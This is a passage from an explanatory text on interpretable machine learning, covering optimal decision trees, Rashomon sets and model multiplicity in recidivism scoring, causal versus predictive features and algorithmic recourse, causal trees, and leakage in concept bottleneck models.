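Researchers disagreed for years about whether this effort pays off. Van der Linden and colleagues tested both kinds of tree on 109 real data sets and found that much of the disagreement came from how earlier studies had limited the trees' size. When both kinds had the same limit of three, four or five questions per path, optimal trees were more accurate on new cases by an average of 1.3, 1.6 and 1.7 percentage points respectively. With no limit, CART was very slightly more accurate than optimal trees with up to five questions per path, but its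 trees were five times larger. This is a strong argument for optimal trees when people want to read the tree. However, the choice of first question is no less delicate in an optimal tree.

### Listing all the good trees

In Akira Kurosawa's 1950 film *Rashomon*, several people give credible but incompatible accounts of the same crime. The statistician Leo Breiman borrowed the title in 2001 for the existence of many different models with about the same error. Arslan and colleagues define the Rashomon set of trees as

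*R* = { *T* : *C*(*T*, *D*) ≤ (1 + *ε*) *C*(*T\**, *D*) }

where *T\** is the best tree up to the chosen depth and *ε* is the tolerance. For the lender, a tolerance of 5% means a score of at most 0.0315, and exactly two trees qualify, the two we already know. Real data can give vastly larger sets. Ten features and a depth of four may be enough for over a trillion trees.

One could look for these trees by training repeatedly on random samples of the data. *Exploring the Whole Rashomon Set of Sparse Decision Trees* (2022) tried this with GOSDT, one of the programs for optimal trees, and found few distinct members of the set. Many samples produced the same optimal tree, and many others produced trees that were not near-optimal on the full data. The second result is also evidence that even optimal trees can be unstable, since leaving out some of the cases was enough to change the tree that much.

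The same paper introduced TreeFARMS, the first program guaranteed to find every tree in the set. Its user has to choose the tolerance in advance, and the trees come out in no particular order. If the tolerance is too large, the program may run out of time or memory before it has found the best trees. SORTD, a program by Arslan and colleagues, lists the trees from best to worst, so the user can stop once they have enough.

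SORTD does this by keeping a sorted list of subtrees for each side of a question. Suppose lower scores are better, and the two best subtrees score 0.10 and 0.40 on the left and 0.10 and 0.32 on the right. The best tree combines the best subtree from each side and scores 0.20. To find the next best tree, the program tries moving one step down each list, which gives scores of 0.42 and 0.50. It returns the tree that scores 0.42 and keeps the other for later. The same procedure works inside each subtree, so the program builds trees only when it needs them. On 30 benchmark data sets, it was up to a hundred times faster than TreeFARMS. Both programs need features with yes-or-no values, so someone has to turn a number such as age into questions like "under 21?" beforehand.

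Arslan and colleagues used such a list to check how much the single best tree reveals about the data. They ranked each feature by how much worse the trees became when the program could not use it, then compared the ranking from the best tree alone with the ranking from the best 10,000. The top five features largely agreed on 19 of 29 data sets, but the full rankings agreed closely on only 5. Using the best 100 trees instead of one raised these numbers to 26 and 17. People who read one tree to learn which features matter in general will often get the main ones right, but the order of the rest is unreliable.

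### How often good models disagree about a person

Whether the models in a Rashomon set disagree matters more to the person who gets the decision than how many models there are. Singh and Castillo (2026), in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, studied this for RisCanvi, a tool that prisons in Catalonia have used since 2009 to assess the risk that a person will return to prison. They used the records of about 17,500 releases to train simple points-based models on 43 features, with whole-number weights that could only raise the risk when a feature got worse. They then searched for other models that were within one percentage point of the best they had found and had similarly small differences in error rates between groups. This gave them 78 models, which they tested on 1,881 people released in 2019.

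Two models picked at random from the 78 made the same prediction about a random person 91% of the time. For nearly 70% of people, all 78 predictions were the same. For the other 500 or more people, the prediction depended on which model the prison service used.

Two models that are each wrong about 30% of people could disagree about as many as 60% of people, if they were never wrong about the same person. The models here disagreed less than this because they mostly made the same mistakes, and their disagreements were mainly about people whose scores were close to the threshold. But Singh and Castillo suggest that their restrictions on the weights and error rates may have increased the agreement, and earlier studies of other data, including a well-known American dataset on recidivism, found much more disagreement. The 78 models are also only those the search found, so the true share of people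 with a disputed prediction could be higher.

The weights varied widely between models, even though the predictions were usually the same. A prisoner could therefore get the same risk level from two equally good models and be told to work on different things.

Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, found similar patterns in neural networks. For each of five data sets, they trained pools of 100 networks that differed only in some random aspect of training, such as the starting weights or the order of the training cases. They measured ambiguity, the share of inputs on which at least two of the near-best networks disagree. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, ambiguity reached about 50%, although the networks' accuracies typically differed by less than a percentage point. On pictures of clothing, ambiguity was mostly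 below 20%.

Ambiguity can overstate how much models disagree. If 77 of 78 models make the same prediction about a person, that person counts as fully ambiguous, even though two models picked at random will agree over 97% of the time. However, the model used for someone in prison may be the one whose prediction differs from the rest.

Apicella and colleagues also took pairs of networks that gave the same answer for the same input, and used four post-hoc methods to score how much each network relied on each feature. The top features often differed. On the three tabular data sets, they generally overlapped least when the networks had started from different random weights. This is weaker evidence than the different weights in the RisCanvi scores. Anyone can see the different reasons in a points score or a tree by reading the model itself, whereas the methods that score a network's features can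 themselves be unstable, as SHAP rankings are.

A larger Rashomon set didn't reliably mean more disagreement. Shuffling the order of the training cases tended to produce many near-best networks that mostly agreed, while changing the starting weights often produced fewer networks, which disagreed more. So the possibility that a trillion trees fit a small data set isn't alarming by itself. Many of them could be like the lender's two trees, which take different paths to the same decisions.

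### Whether simple models are less accurate

All this matters most if small trees are accurate enough to use. The best-known example behind Rudin's claim that simple models can match complex ones is a list of rules from a program called CORELS, which predicts whether someone will be arrested within two years:

- If the person is a man aged 18 to 20, predict arrest.
- Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict arrest.
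- Otherwise, if the person has more than three priors, predict arrest.
- Otherwise, predict no arrest.

CORELS minimises the same kind of objective as the programs for optimal trees, with a penalty for each rule instead of each leaf. It took less than a minute to find this list and prove it optimal. On data from Broward County, Florida, the three rules had similar rates of true and false positives to COMPAS, a proprietary score that uses more than 130 factors. American courts use COMPAS in bail and parole decisions.

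This is a good argument against buying COMPAS but a weak test of the general claim. Rudin herself says that COMPAS isn't a machine learning model, because experts designed it by hand. Matching it doesn't show that three rules can match the best model a learning program could find.

RisCanvi provides a better test of Rudin's claim, which holds up well there. Singh and Castillo compared their points scores with CatBoost, which an outside audit had recommended as a replacement for the existing tool. CatBoost builds many trees in sequence, each correcting the errors of the ones before. They used balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy for people who returned to prison and the accuracy for people who didn't. For the people released in 2019, balanced accuracy was 70.7% with CatBoost, 70.0% with the points scores and 55.3% with the existing tool.

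It does worse across many kinds of data. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) cites an older finding by the statistician David Hand that simple models often reach over 90% of the predictive power of complex ones on a standard collection of data sets. But complex models have improved a lot since then. In a leaderboard from *TabArena* (2025), a benchmark for tabular data, the strongest methods were neural networks and boosted trees, the family that includes CatBoost. By late 2026, tabular foundation models had overtaken both. These are neural networks that developers train in advance on a huge number of tables, often synthetic ones. They can then predict the missing outcomes in a new table without further training.

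*TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) gives the TabArena results for 99 methods on 51 data sets at the end of October 2026. The Elo ratings work as in chess, and a random forest (an average of many trees) with default settings is fixed at 1,000. The last column shows the percentage by which switching to the best method for each data set would reduce a method's error, averaged across the data sets.

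| Method | Type | Elo | Possible cut in error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kumo-Tabular | foundation model | 1,957 | 4.4% |
| LightGBM, tuned | boosted trees | 1,368 | 17.7% |
| EBM, tuned | additive model | 1,220 | 21.2% |
| Random forest, default | averaged trees | 1,000 | 28.0% |
| Linear model, tuned | weighted sum | 949 | 34.6% |

The EBM (explainable boosting machine) is the strongest readable model here. It adds up a separate curve for each feature, sometimes with terms for pairs of features, and people can inspect every curve. Under the usual Elo formula, LightGBM's lead of about 150 points means that it would beat the EBM on roughly 70% of data sets. Kumo-Tabular would beat the EBM on almost 99%.

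Elo counts wins but ignores their size, so it can make small differences look large. *TabTune* (2025) reports mean accuracies of about 85–88% for foundation models and 83–86% for boosted trees, and describes the improvement as moderate. Two or three points may not matter to a small lender, but they could matter a great deal in a hospital that screens a million people. *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) reports that a version of its foundation model came first on both the smaller and larger data sets in TabArena, and in both classification and the prediction of numbers.

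Simple models do better on some collections of data sets. In Cheng and colleagues' tables for 98 classification data sets from another benchmark, BeyondArena, a tuned linear model scored slightly higher than the default random forest (918 against 889). It still scored well below boosted trees, and further below the foundation models.

None of the 99 methods in the TabArena table is a single small tree, so we have to estimate where one would rank. I expect it would rank well below the random forest on most of these data sets. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) describes the main weaknesses of single trees: they tend to overfit, become large and cumbersome when there are many features, and can test only one feature at a time. A tree of depth five tests at most five features for any one person. If forty features each carry a little information, it has to ignore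 most of them, whereas a linear model or a boosted ensemble can add them all up.

Allowing only one feature per question also makes it hard for a tree to represent simple rules that combine features. Suppose people tend to default when their debt is more than a third of their income. A tree with separate features for debt and income can only approximate this rule with a staircase of thresholds, and each step adds another leaf. If someone adds the ratio of debt to income as a feature, the tree needs only one question. This is close to what Rudin means by structured data with meaningful features, and it is why Rudin's claim about such data depends so much on the work people do before training. A benchmark with fixed tables leaves out that work, so it can't fully test Rudin's argument that readable models lead people to improve their data.

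The claim of "no significant difference in performance" is now out of date for structured data in general. The weaker claim that some high-stakes problems have simple models as good as any other still stands for cases like RisCanvi, although Singh and Castillo didn't try a foundation model. Rudin also proposes settling the matter case by case, by requiring organisations that introduce a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same problem. That seems right to me, because an average over 51 data sets doesn't show how much accuracy a prison service or a lender would lose by using an interpretable model on its own data.

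### What a large Rashomon set means for the stated reason

Rashomon sets help to explain why simple models are well suited to predicting recidivism. Apicella and colleagues summarise work by Lesia Semenova, Rudin and Ronald Parr, which found that if a problem has many near-optimal models, some of them are likely to be simple. Later work by the same group found that noisier data tend to make the set of near-optimal models larger. Whether someone returns to prison depends on many things that aren't in the records, which limits how well even a complicated model can predict it, so a short list of rules can do about as well. This is a reason for optimism about simple models, but it doesn't guarantee that one will do well on a particular data set.

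If thousands of trees are equally good, the data don't determine which one the lender should use or which reason a rejected applicant gets, so the stated reason depends partly on someone's choice. Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi (2025), in *Systemizing Multiplicity*, distinguish three kinds of choice that developers make. Some are intentional, such as picking a simpler model so that people can read it. Others are conventional, such as using a popular method without checking that it suits the problem. The rest are arbitrary, such as the choice of a random seed. Most real choices combine more than one of these kinds.

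Jain, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Allocation Multiplicity*, object to calling the use of one good model arbitrary. They follow a definition on which a model is arbitrary only if it doesn't serve the decision-maker's purposes, and every model in the Rashomon set serves them about equally well. They accept that relying on one model may be unfair for other reasons, for example if many organisations use it and the same people lose out each time. I think this is a fair point about the choice of model, but not about the reason an applicant is given. Telling applicant 1 about the missed payment would serve the lender's purposes as well as telling them about the debt, so those purposes can't explain which one applicant 1 hears about.

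The reason given is still true, since the missed payment did cause that tree's decision. But the applicant can't conclude that any sensible model would have counted it against them. Even agreement among all the good models doesn't prove that they are right. Jain and colleagues point out that biases in the available data can lead every model in the set to classify some qualified people as risky.

An organisation can at least choose between the models deliberately. Singh and Castillo propose giving each prisoner the lowest risk score that any of the 78 models produces, because the person whose liberty is at stake should get the benefit of the doubt. Compared with the ordinary points scores, this cut the share of people wrongly labelled as likely to return to prison from 43% to 28%, but raised the share of people who did return and whom the system missed from 17% to 31%. Every assessment would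 still come from one readable score, but different prisoners would get their reasons from different models.

Advice on how to change a decision is harder to keep valid than the decision itself. Ganesh and colleagues note that a change which would flip the outcome under one model often fails under another from the same Rashomon set. A rejected applicant may spend a year doing what the lender's tree seemed to require and still be rejected, because the lender has since trained a new, equally accurate tree.

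## Causes of a prediction and causes in the world

A rejected applicant's efforts can be wasted even without retraining. High debt can cause a tree to reject someone even if debt has no effect on whether people repay their loans. Whether debt affects repayment is a fact about borrowers that can't be learned from the tree alone.

### A feature that predicts but doesn't cause

Suppose that people with unstable incomes tend to build up debt and also tend to default, but that debt itself makes no difference to defaults. The lender records debt but knows nothing about how stable anyone's income is. Here are 1,000 past borrowers, including the column that the lender can't see:

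| Income (not recorded) | Debt | Borrowers | Defaults |
|---|---|---|---|
| unstable | high | 400 | 200 |
| unstable | low | 100 | 50 |
| stable | high | 100 | 10 |
| stable | low | 400 | 40 |

Half of borrowers with unstable incomes default, and a tenth of other borrowers do, regardless of how much debt they have. The lender sees only that 42% of borrowers with high debt defaulted (210 of 500), compared with 18% of those with low debt (90 of 500). If the lender wants to decline anyone whose risk is above 25%, a tree with one question about debt is the best it can do with these records. The tree's predictions will be right on average for new borrowers from the same population.

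Suppose a charity pays off everyone's debts before they apply. The tree then predicts an 18% chance of default for each of the 1,000 people, which implies 180 defaults. But 300 people will still default, because nobody's income has changed.

The two figures come from different averages. Let *Y* be default, *D* debt and *U* income stability. Among people who happen to have low debt, only a fifth have unstable incomes:

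*P*(*Y* | *D* = low) = Σᵤ *P*(*Y* | low, *u*) *P*(*u* | low) = 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.18

If someone sets everyone's debt to low, which Pearl writes as *do*(*D* = low), half of the people with low debt have unstable incomes, as in the whole population:

*P*(*Y* | *do*(*D* = low)) = Σᵤ *P*(*Y* | low, *u*) *P*(*u*) = 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.30

Income stability is a confounder here, meaning it affects both debt and default, and debt is a proxy for it. The blog post *What's Wrong with Post-hoc XAI Methods for Loan Approval Systems?* gives premium bank accounts as another likely proxy. People with one rarely default, probably because they are wealthy, but opening one wouldn't stop anyone from defaulting.

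Reading the tree more carefully wouldn't reveal the problem, because the lender's records and the tree would look exactly the same if debt really did cause defaults at these rates. If the lender recorded income stability, CART would split on that first, and debt would then add nothing to the predictions. But someone would have to suspect that income stability mattered before collecting the data.

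*A Step Towards Inherently Interpretable Causal Machine Learning Models For Decision Support* tests readable models on a simulated factory, where batch size affects both the number of workers and the energy used, but the number of workers has no effect on energy use. Every model trained in the ordinary way gave the number of workers substantial weight. One of them, an additive model like the EBM, had an error of 0.22% on new batches but 10.2% when predicting how much energy the factory would use if every batch had 300 units. Boosted trees, which are much harder to read, did about as badly on that prediction (11.5%). An additive model built on a diagram of what causes what had an error of 0.41%.

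The diagram was the true one, though, which nobody has for a real factory. On four benchmark data sets, the causal versions still answered what-if questions better, but every model's error was over 100%.

### Asthma and pneumonia

The best-known real case comes from a project in the mid-1990s to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die. Hospitals would admit the high-risk patients and treat the others at home. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, describe what happened. Neural networks were the most accurate models. On one data set they had an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a readable linear model. (AUC is the chance that a model gives a random patient who died a higher risk than a random patient who survived.)

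The project also tried a program that learned readable rules, one of which was that patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying from pneumonia. This was true of the data because patients with asthma usually went straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. A hospital that followed the rule might have sent patients with asthma home, and without hospital care their risk would have been much higher.

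The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the same pattern. They could have fixed that, for example by removing asthma from the data and retraining, but they rejected the networks because they couldn't tell what else needed fixing. If pregnant women had also received aggressive treatment, for instance, a network might have learned that pregnancy lowers the risk. The project used logistic regression instead. It had learned the asthma pattern too, but anyone could see the weight on asthma and change it.

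Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained an additive model of the same type as the EBM on 9,847 patients from the project and tested it on another 4,352. It was slightly more accurate than a random forest (AUC 0.857 against 0.846), and it again had the asthma pattern. It also predicted a lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain. The researchers suspected that these patients had also received earlier or more aggressive care, but they would need to investigate before changing the model.

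Because the model was readable, people could find the rule and remove it. To recognize that the rule was dangerous, they also had to know that asthma makes pneumonia worse and that the hospitals had been sending these patients to intensive care. The repair needs outside knowledge too. Setting the asthma term to zero treats a patient with asthma like an otherwise similar patient without it, which still underestimates the risk for a patient with asthma at home. The right value is hard to estimate from the records, because few patients with asthma went without intensive care.

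People are also more likely to question a rule that surprises them. In the same model, cancer raised the predicted risk of death, and the researchers could think of several medical reasons why. They may well be right, but a confounded feature would pass the same inspection if its effect pointed in the expected direction. High debt in the lender's tree is an example, since few people would be surprised that it goes with defaults. Caruana and colleagues warn that it is tempting to read their models causally, although the models are "still based on correlation".

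Whether the asthma rule is a mistake depends on how people use the model. In *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models* (2022), a set of slides, Caruana calls the unrepaired model correct for insurers. An insurer wants to know how many patients will die given the care they normally get, but a doctor deciding whether to provide that care needs to know what would happen without it.

### When advice based on the model fails

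"Algorithmic recourse" means the actions a person can take to reverse an unfavourable decision. The lender rejected applicant 2, who had high debt and no missed payments. The statement "Reduce your debt and you will be approved" is true of the tree if the applicant's payment record stays the same. But if applicant 2 uses the money for the next few phone bills to pay off the debt and then misses a bill, the tree will reject the application at the question about missed payments.

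Advice can also recommend a larger change than the applicant needs. *Algorithmic Recourse* (Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera, 2020) gives the example of a bank that approves a loan if salary plus five times savings reaches $225,000. An applicant with a salary of $75,000 and savings of $25,000 is $25,000 short. If savings stayed fixed, the applicant would need a $25,000 raise. But if people save 30% of their salary, a $10,000 raise also adds $3,000 to savings, which is enough to reach the threshold (85,000 + 5 × 28,000 = 225,000).

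Let *h* be the model, *x*₁ the feature the person changes by *δ*, and *x*₂ a feature that depends on *x*₁ through a function *f*. The two interventions are:

- Change one input to the model: *h*(*x*₁ + *δ*, *x*₂)
- Change the feature in the world: *h*(*x*₁ + *δ*, *x*₂ + *f*(*x*₁ + *δ*) − *f*(*x*₁))

The second line adds a term for the action's effect on the other feature. With more features, we apply the same correction to each one that the person doesn't set directly, working from causes to effects. Karimi and colleagues prove that advice from the first line is guaranteed to work in general only if the features a person changes have no effect on the model's other inputs.

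In some cases, no amount of effort is enough to change a decision. Plečko, Wang and Bareinboim (2026), in *Causal Algorithmic Recourse*, consider a lender that requires income to exceed spending by 1 unit, and an applicant whose income exceeds spending by only 0.5. If spending rises by *α* for each extra unit of income, the applicant needs a raise of 1/(2(1 − *α*)). That is 0.5 when *α* is 0 and 1 when *α* is 0.5. When *α* is 1 or more, no raise is enough.

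Karimi and colleagues also tried their method on German credit data. For 50 people whom a decision tree had rated as risky, advice that ignored the links between features required on average 65% more effort than advice that used them. One man, rated as risky by one of their models, would have had to wait six years if the advice ignored those links, but could reapply after a year for a smaller loan if it used them. But these figures are calculated from an assumed causal diagram, and nobody followed the advice to see if it worked.

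The second line of the formula is hard to use because *f* describes the world, and the lender doesn't have it. The line also assumes that everything else about the person stays the same, which Plečko and colleagues point out is often false when someone tries again later. For example, a student who resits an exam after going to office hours may have slept better or worse than the first time.

Even perfect knowledge of the model and unlimited data may not be enough to predict how an action will change a particular person's result. Plečko and colleagues describe two possible worlds. In both, a person's score before acting is *U*, which is equally likely to be positive or negative. After acting, the score is 1 + *U* in the first world and 1 − *U* in the second. The two populations look identical, even in an experiment. But if the pass mark is 1, a person who starts at 0.5 rises to 1.5 and passes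 in the first world, and stays at 0.5 and fails in the second.

One response is to restrict which features the model uses. In *From Black-box to Causal-box*, Hwang, Pan and Bareinboim study when ordinary records determine what a model would have predicted if a feature had been different. They prove that the records are guaranteed to do so only if the model uses nothing that the feature affects, apart from the feature itself. If debt affects missed payments, a lender that wants to know what its model would have predicted at a different level of debt would have to remove missed payments from the model, and would probably lose accuracy.

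Advice can also change the decision without changing the outcome. In the example of 1,000 borrowers, anyone who pays off a debt gets approved but is no more likely to repay the new loan. The lender then finds that 30% of its low-debt customers default instead of 18%, and retrains its model. *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse* (Avasarala, Gupta and Jabbari, 2026) models this cycle, in which people game the predictions, accuracy falls and the advice stops working after retraining. In the paper's experiments on credit data, models that accounted for the effects of people's actions gave people less incentive to manipulate features that don't affect the outcome.

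### Trees that estimate the effect of a treatment

Some trees do estimate causes in the world. Athey and Imbens (2015), in *Recursive Partitioning for Heterogeneous Causal Effects*, introduced the causal tree, which divides people into groups that respond differently to a treatment. Each person has two potential outcomes, *Y*(1) with the treatment and *Y*(0) without it. The tree estimates the average difference for people with features *x*:

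*τ*(*x*) = *E*[*Y*(1) − *Y*(0) | *X* = *x*]

We see only one of the two outcomes for any person, so we have no correct answers to train on, unlike with defaults. Instead, the estimate for a leaf is the average outcome of the treated people in it minus the average outcome of the untreated.

Suppose the lender offers a repayment plan to 200 of 400 borrowers, chosen at random. It can split the 400 by debt or by whether they are new customers. Each group below has 100 people with the plan and 100 without:

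| Group | Defaults with plan | Defaults without | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| High debt | 25% | 35% | −10 points |
| Low debt | 5% | 15% | −10 points |
| New customers | 10% | 30% | −20 points |
| Existing customers | 20% | 20% | none |

CART would split by debt, because 30% of the high-debt group defaulted overall and only 10% of the low-debt group. It would see no value in asking about new customers, since both of those groups have an overall default rate of 20%. A causal tree makes the opposite choice. Hou and Fernández-Loría (2025), in *Honesty in Causal Forests*, give a simple version of the score it uses to compare questions, where *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the sizes of the two groups:

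*n*₁*n*₂ / (*n*₁ + *n*₂)² × (*τ̂*₁ − *τ̂*₂)²

The score for debt is 0 because the plan works equally well in both groups. The score for new customers is 0.25 × 0.2² = 0.01.

This matters if the lender can afford only 200 places on the plan. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) contrasts choosing people by their risk without treatment, *E*[*Y*(0) | *X*], with choosing them by the effect of treatment. Here, giving the places to the 200 new customers would prevent about 40 defaults, compared with about 20 if they went to the 200 people with high debt.

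A program that compares many possible questions tends to pick ones where chance has exaggerated the difference. Athey and Imbens therefore use one sample to choose the questions and a separate one to estimate the effects in the leaves, which they call "honest" estimation. The usual confidence intervals are valid because the second sample was not used to choose the groups.

Honest estimation can reduce accuracy because it leaves less data for each step. Hou and Fernández-Loría tested causal forests, which average many causal trees, on 7,500 benchmark data sets. In some settings, honest forests needed up to 27% more data to match the accuracy of forests that used all the data for both steps.

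Honesty doesn't guarantee a good estimate in every leaf either. Cattaneo, Klusowski and Yu (2025), in *Accuracy Limits of Causal Trees for Individualized Treatment Effects*, show that greedy splitting can produce leaves with very few people, even in a randomised experiment where the treatment has the same effect on everyone. The estimates in those leaves can be far off even when the average error across all leaves is small. A doctor who uses the tree to estimate the effect for one patient could easily be relying on such a leaf.

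Causal trees also need assumptions that no training program can check for itself. One is that one person's treatment doesn't affect anyone else's outcome. The main one is unconfoundedness:

*W* ⊥ (*Y*(0), *Y*(1)) | *X*

Unconfoundedness is the assumption that, among people with the same recorded features *X*, whether they got the treatment *W* is independent of how they would have fared with or without it. Random assignment makes this true by design. In ordinary records, it requires data on everything that influenced both who got the treatment and how they fared. The assumption may fail if, for example, a judge's decisions depended on how defendants came across in court and nobody recorded it. *ConfoundingSHAP* (2026) notes that a feature may strongly predict who gets a treatment without being a confounder, if it has no direct effect on the outcome.

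Even when the assumptions hold, the causal claim is only about the treatment. The lender's experiment shows that the plan prevents defaults among new customers, but not that it works because they are new. They may be younger, and their age may be the reason. The questions on a causal tree's path can be proxies too.

Causal claims about the world depend on a study's design and assumptions, whether or not anyone can read the model. The causal forests in *Estimation and Inference of Heterogeneous Treatment Effects using Random Forests* (2015) average too many trees for anyone to follow by hand. Such a forest could still support a claim about the repayment plan's effect, because the lender assigned the plan at random. The lender's tree for approving loans is far easier to read, but to claim that debt causes defaults, the lender would need an experiment on debt, or good reason to think it had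 recorded everything that affects both debt and defaults.

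## Interpretable models with neural networks inside

The lender's tree can use debt because the lender's records have a column for it. A photograph has only pixels, and nobody can identify a bird from the brightness of one pixel. Wan, Dunlap and colleagues (2020) report in *Making decision trees accurate again* that decision trees are up to 40 percentage points less accurate than neural networks on sets of photographs.

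A common solution is to use a neural network to answer the questions and a readable model to turn the answers into a decision. Anyone can follow the readable model, but the network's answers are only numbers with names attached, and it takes experiments to find out whether the names are right.

### Concept bottleneck models

*Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen et al., 2020) describes a model with two parts. A network *g* takes a picture *x* and gives a score for each of several concepts that people chose in advance, such as "red wings". A simpler model *f* then computes the output *f*(*g*(*x*)) using only these scores. The scores are the bottleneck because the picture can affect the output only through them.

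Training requires pictures labelled with both the right answer *y* and the right concepts *c*. One version trains both parts jointly, by minimising this sum over all the training pictures:

*L*(*f*(*g*(*x*)), *y*) + *λ* Σⱼ *L*(*g*ⱼ(*x*), *c*ⱼ)

The first term penalises wrong outputs, and the second penalises concept scores that disagree with the concept labels. A larger *λ* gives the second term more weight. In the sequential version, *g* learns the concepts first and *f* then learns from *g*'s scores. In the independent version, *f* learns from the true concept labels instead.

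Koh and colleagues tried this on knee x-rays, with ten concepts such as bone spurs, and on photographs of 200 bird species, with 112 concepts. The joint model graded arthritis slightly better than an ordinary network (an error of 0.418 against 0.441 on a scale from 0 to 3) but misidentified more of the birds (19.9% against 17.5%).

If *f* is a weighted sum, we can calculate how far each concept moved the result away from the result for an average picture. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (Park, 2026) does this for a photograph of a rose-breasted grosbeak. The two largest contributions came from very low scores for "solid belly pattern" and "solid breast pattern", so the model identified the bird largely by features it lacked.

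### When a score carries more than its name

Suppose the lender's only data are scanned bank statements. A network uses them to give each applicant a "high debt" score, and a score above 0.5 counts as a yes. As in the earlier example, unstable income rather than debt causes defaults, and nobody has given the model a concept for income.

| Debt | Income | "High debt" score | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
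| high | unstable | 0.95 | decline |
| high | stable | 0.75 | approve |
| low | unstable | 0.35 | decline |
| low | stable | 0.10 | approve |

The network is right about everyone's debt. If the debt score is above 0.5, a small tree declines anyone above 0.85 and approves the rest. If the score is 0.5 or lower, the tree declines anyone above 0.2 and approves the rest. Every question in the tree is about the debt score, and the tree follows its rules exactly. But the output depends only on income, which the network encodes in the score's decimals.

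This is concept leakage, and joint training encourages it because hiding income in the debt score reduces the first term of the loss and may barely increase the second. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) defines this form of leakage as *I*(*Ĉ*; *Y*) > *I*(*C*; *Y*), where *I* measures how much information one variable carries about another. Here, the debt score *Ĉ* carries more information about default *Y* than the true debt *C* does. A score can also leak information about another concept.

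Leakage can also happen without joint training. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, trained a network to score handwritten digits for two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5", using pictures that included no 4s or 5s. A second network then used the two scores to predict whether each digit was odd or even. It reached 69% accuracy, whereas the true concept labels would have allowed only 50% because they were "no" for every picture. The "is a 4" score reflects how close a picture comes to counting as a 4, which differs between, say, a 9 and a 0.

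In another of their experiments, the right answer was "yes" if at least two of three independent facts were true, but the bottleneck had concepts for only two of the facts. A network that used the true values of those two reached an AUC of 0.875. It couldn't do better, because the two facts disagree in half of all cases, and the third then determines the answer. The jointly trained bottleneck model reached 0.999, so information about the missing fact must have come through the scores for the other two.

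Ragkousis and Parbhoo (2024), in *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models*, use decision trees to find where leakage happens. They first train a tree on the true yes-or-no concepts, then let the program add questions at the end of each path about the exact scores of concepts already on that path. If such a question helps to separate the cases, the score must contain information that the yes-or-no answer doesn't.

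On handwritten digits described by features such as length and thickness, the original tree was right 47.2% of the time. With extra questions about jointly trained scores, the tree's accuracy rose to 83.2%, while the accuracy of the concepts fell from 89.9% to 83.4%. In a test on birds, the tree could separate red-bellied from red-headed woodpeckers only with an extra question about whether the score for "solid breast pattern" was below 70%. That may be harmless if the score reflects how solid the pattern looks, but a reader can't tell from the path whether it does.

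Park ran a more drastic test on small photographs of 100 kinds of object, shuffling the concept labels among the training pictures so that the names meant nothing. A model that passed on only yes-or-no concepts dropped to 1% accuracy, the same as guessing. A "label-free" model takes its list of concepts from a language model and learns its scores from CLIP, a network that matches pictures with text. It was still right 65.3% of the time, about the same as without shuffling, so its accuracy hardly depended on what the concept names meant.

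### Whether the network looks at the right part of the picture

A concept score can be accurate for the wrong reason even if it leaks nothing about the final answer. In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?*, Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2024) blacked out parts of bird photographs and measured how much the concept scores changed. Hiding the part a concept describes changed that concept's score by 0.113 on average, compared with 0.107 for hiding an unrelated part. In one example, the model still predicted the tail's colour with the tail blacked out.

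This probably happens because the colours of a bird's parts are correlated, so a network can predict the tail's colour from the head and body. This works for ordinary birds, but a bird with an unusual tail may get the same score as one with an ordinary tail. Raman and colleagues found that training on more varied combinations of concepts reduced a related problem, in which scores for a concept varied widely between pictures with the same true label.

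Correlated concepts can't be the whole explanation. Seven-layer networks identified every shape correctly in artificial pictures where each shape was independent of the others, but deliberately chosen changes elsewhere in the picture could still move a concept's score by 0.9 or more on a scale from 0 to 1. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) reports similar evidence from heat maps, none of which highlighted the leg for the concept "leg color", although heat maps can be unreliable.

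### Correcting a concept by hand

The bottleneck makes it easy to replace a wrong concept score with the right value, run *f* again and see whether the output improves. When Koh and colleagues did this for two concepts per knee x-ray, the error fell from over 0.4 to about 0.3. But for a joint model with a very small *λ*, using the true concept values made the error slightly larger.

The lender's example shows how that can happen. If someone replaces the score of 0.75 with 1 because the applicant has high debt, the tree declines an applicant it would have approved. The network had already got the debt right, so the correction only removes the information about income hidden in the score.

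Park's label-free model has the same problem. On photographs of ten kinds of object, its accuracy fell from 86.7% to 77.8% after corrections to 50 concepts, while the accuracy of the model with yes-or-no concepts rose from 86.8% to 89.3%. The "true" values in this test were CLIP's labels, which can also be wrong.

The results for birds look much better. Five corrections raised the accuracy of Park's model from 72.4% to 96.9%, and that of the ordinary yes-or-no model from 67.3% to 76.8%. But the bird labels give every member of a species the same concepts, so each correction is a clue to the species even if that bird looks different. Koh and colleagues call their own results on these labels optimistic, both for this reason and because they assumed that experts never make mistakes. When Park made 20% of the answers wrong, the yes-or-no model's average accuracy over the whole series of corrections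 fell from 96% to 83%.

Park's model gains more from each correction because it updates the other concepts too. If a user says that the crown is black, the model raises its score for a black throat, since the two often go together. This is sensible for a user who wants the right species. But the correction isn't an intervention on a single variable, so to find the effect of the crown score alone, someone would have to hold the other scores fixed.

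### Whether leakage is always bad

Preventing leakage can greatly reduce accuracy when the list of concepts is incomplete. With only 45 bird concepts, Ragkousis and Parbhoo's yes-or-no tree was right 46.5% of the time, compared with 84.4% for an ordinary network.

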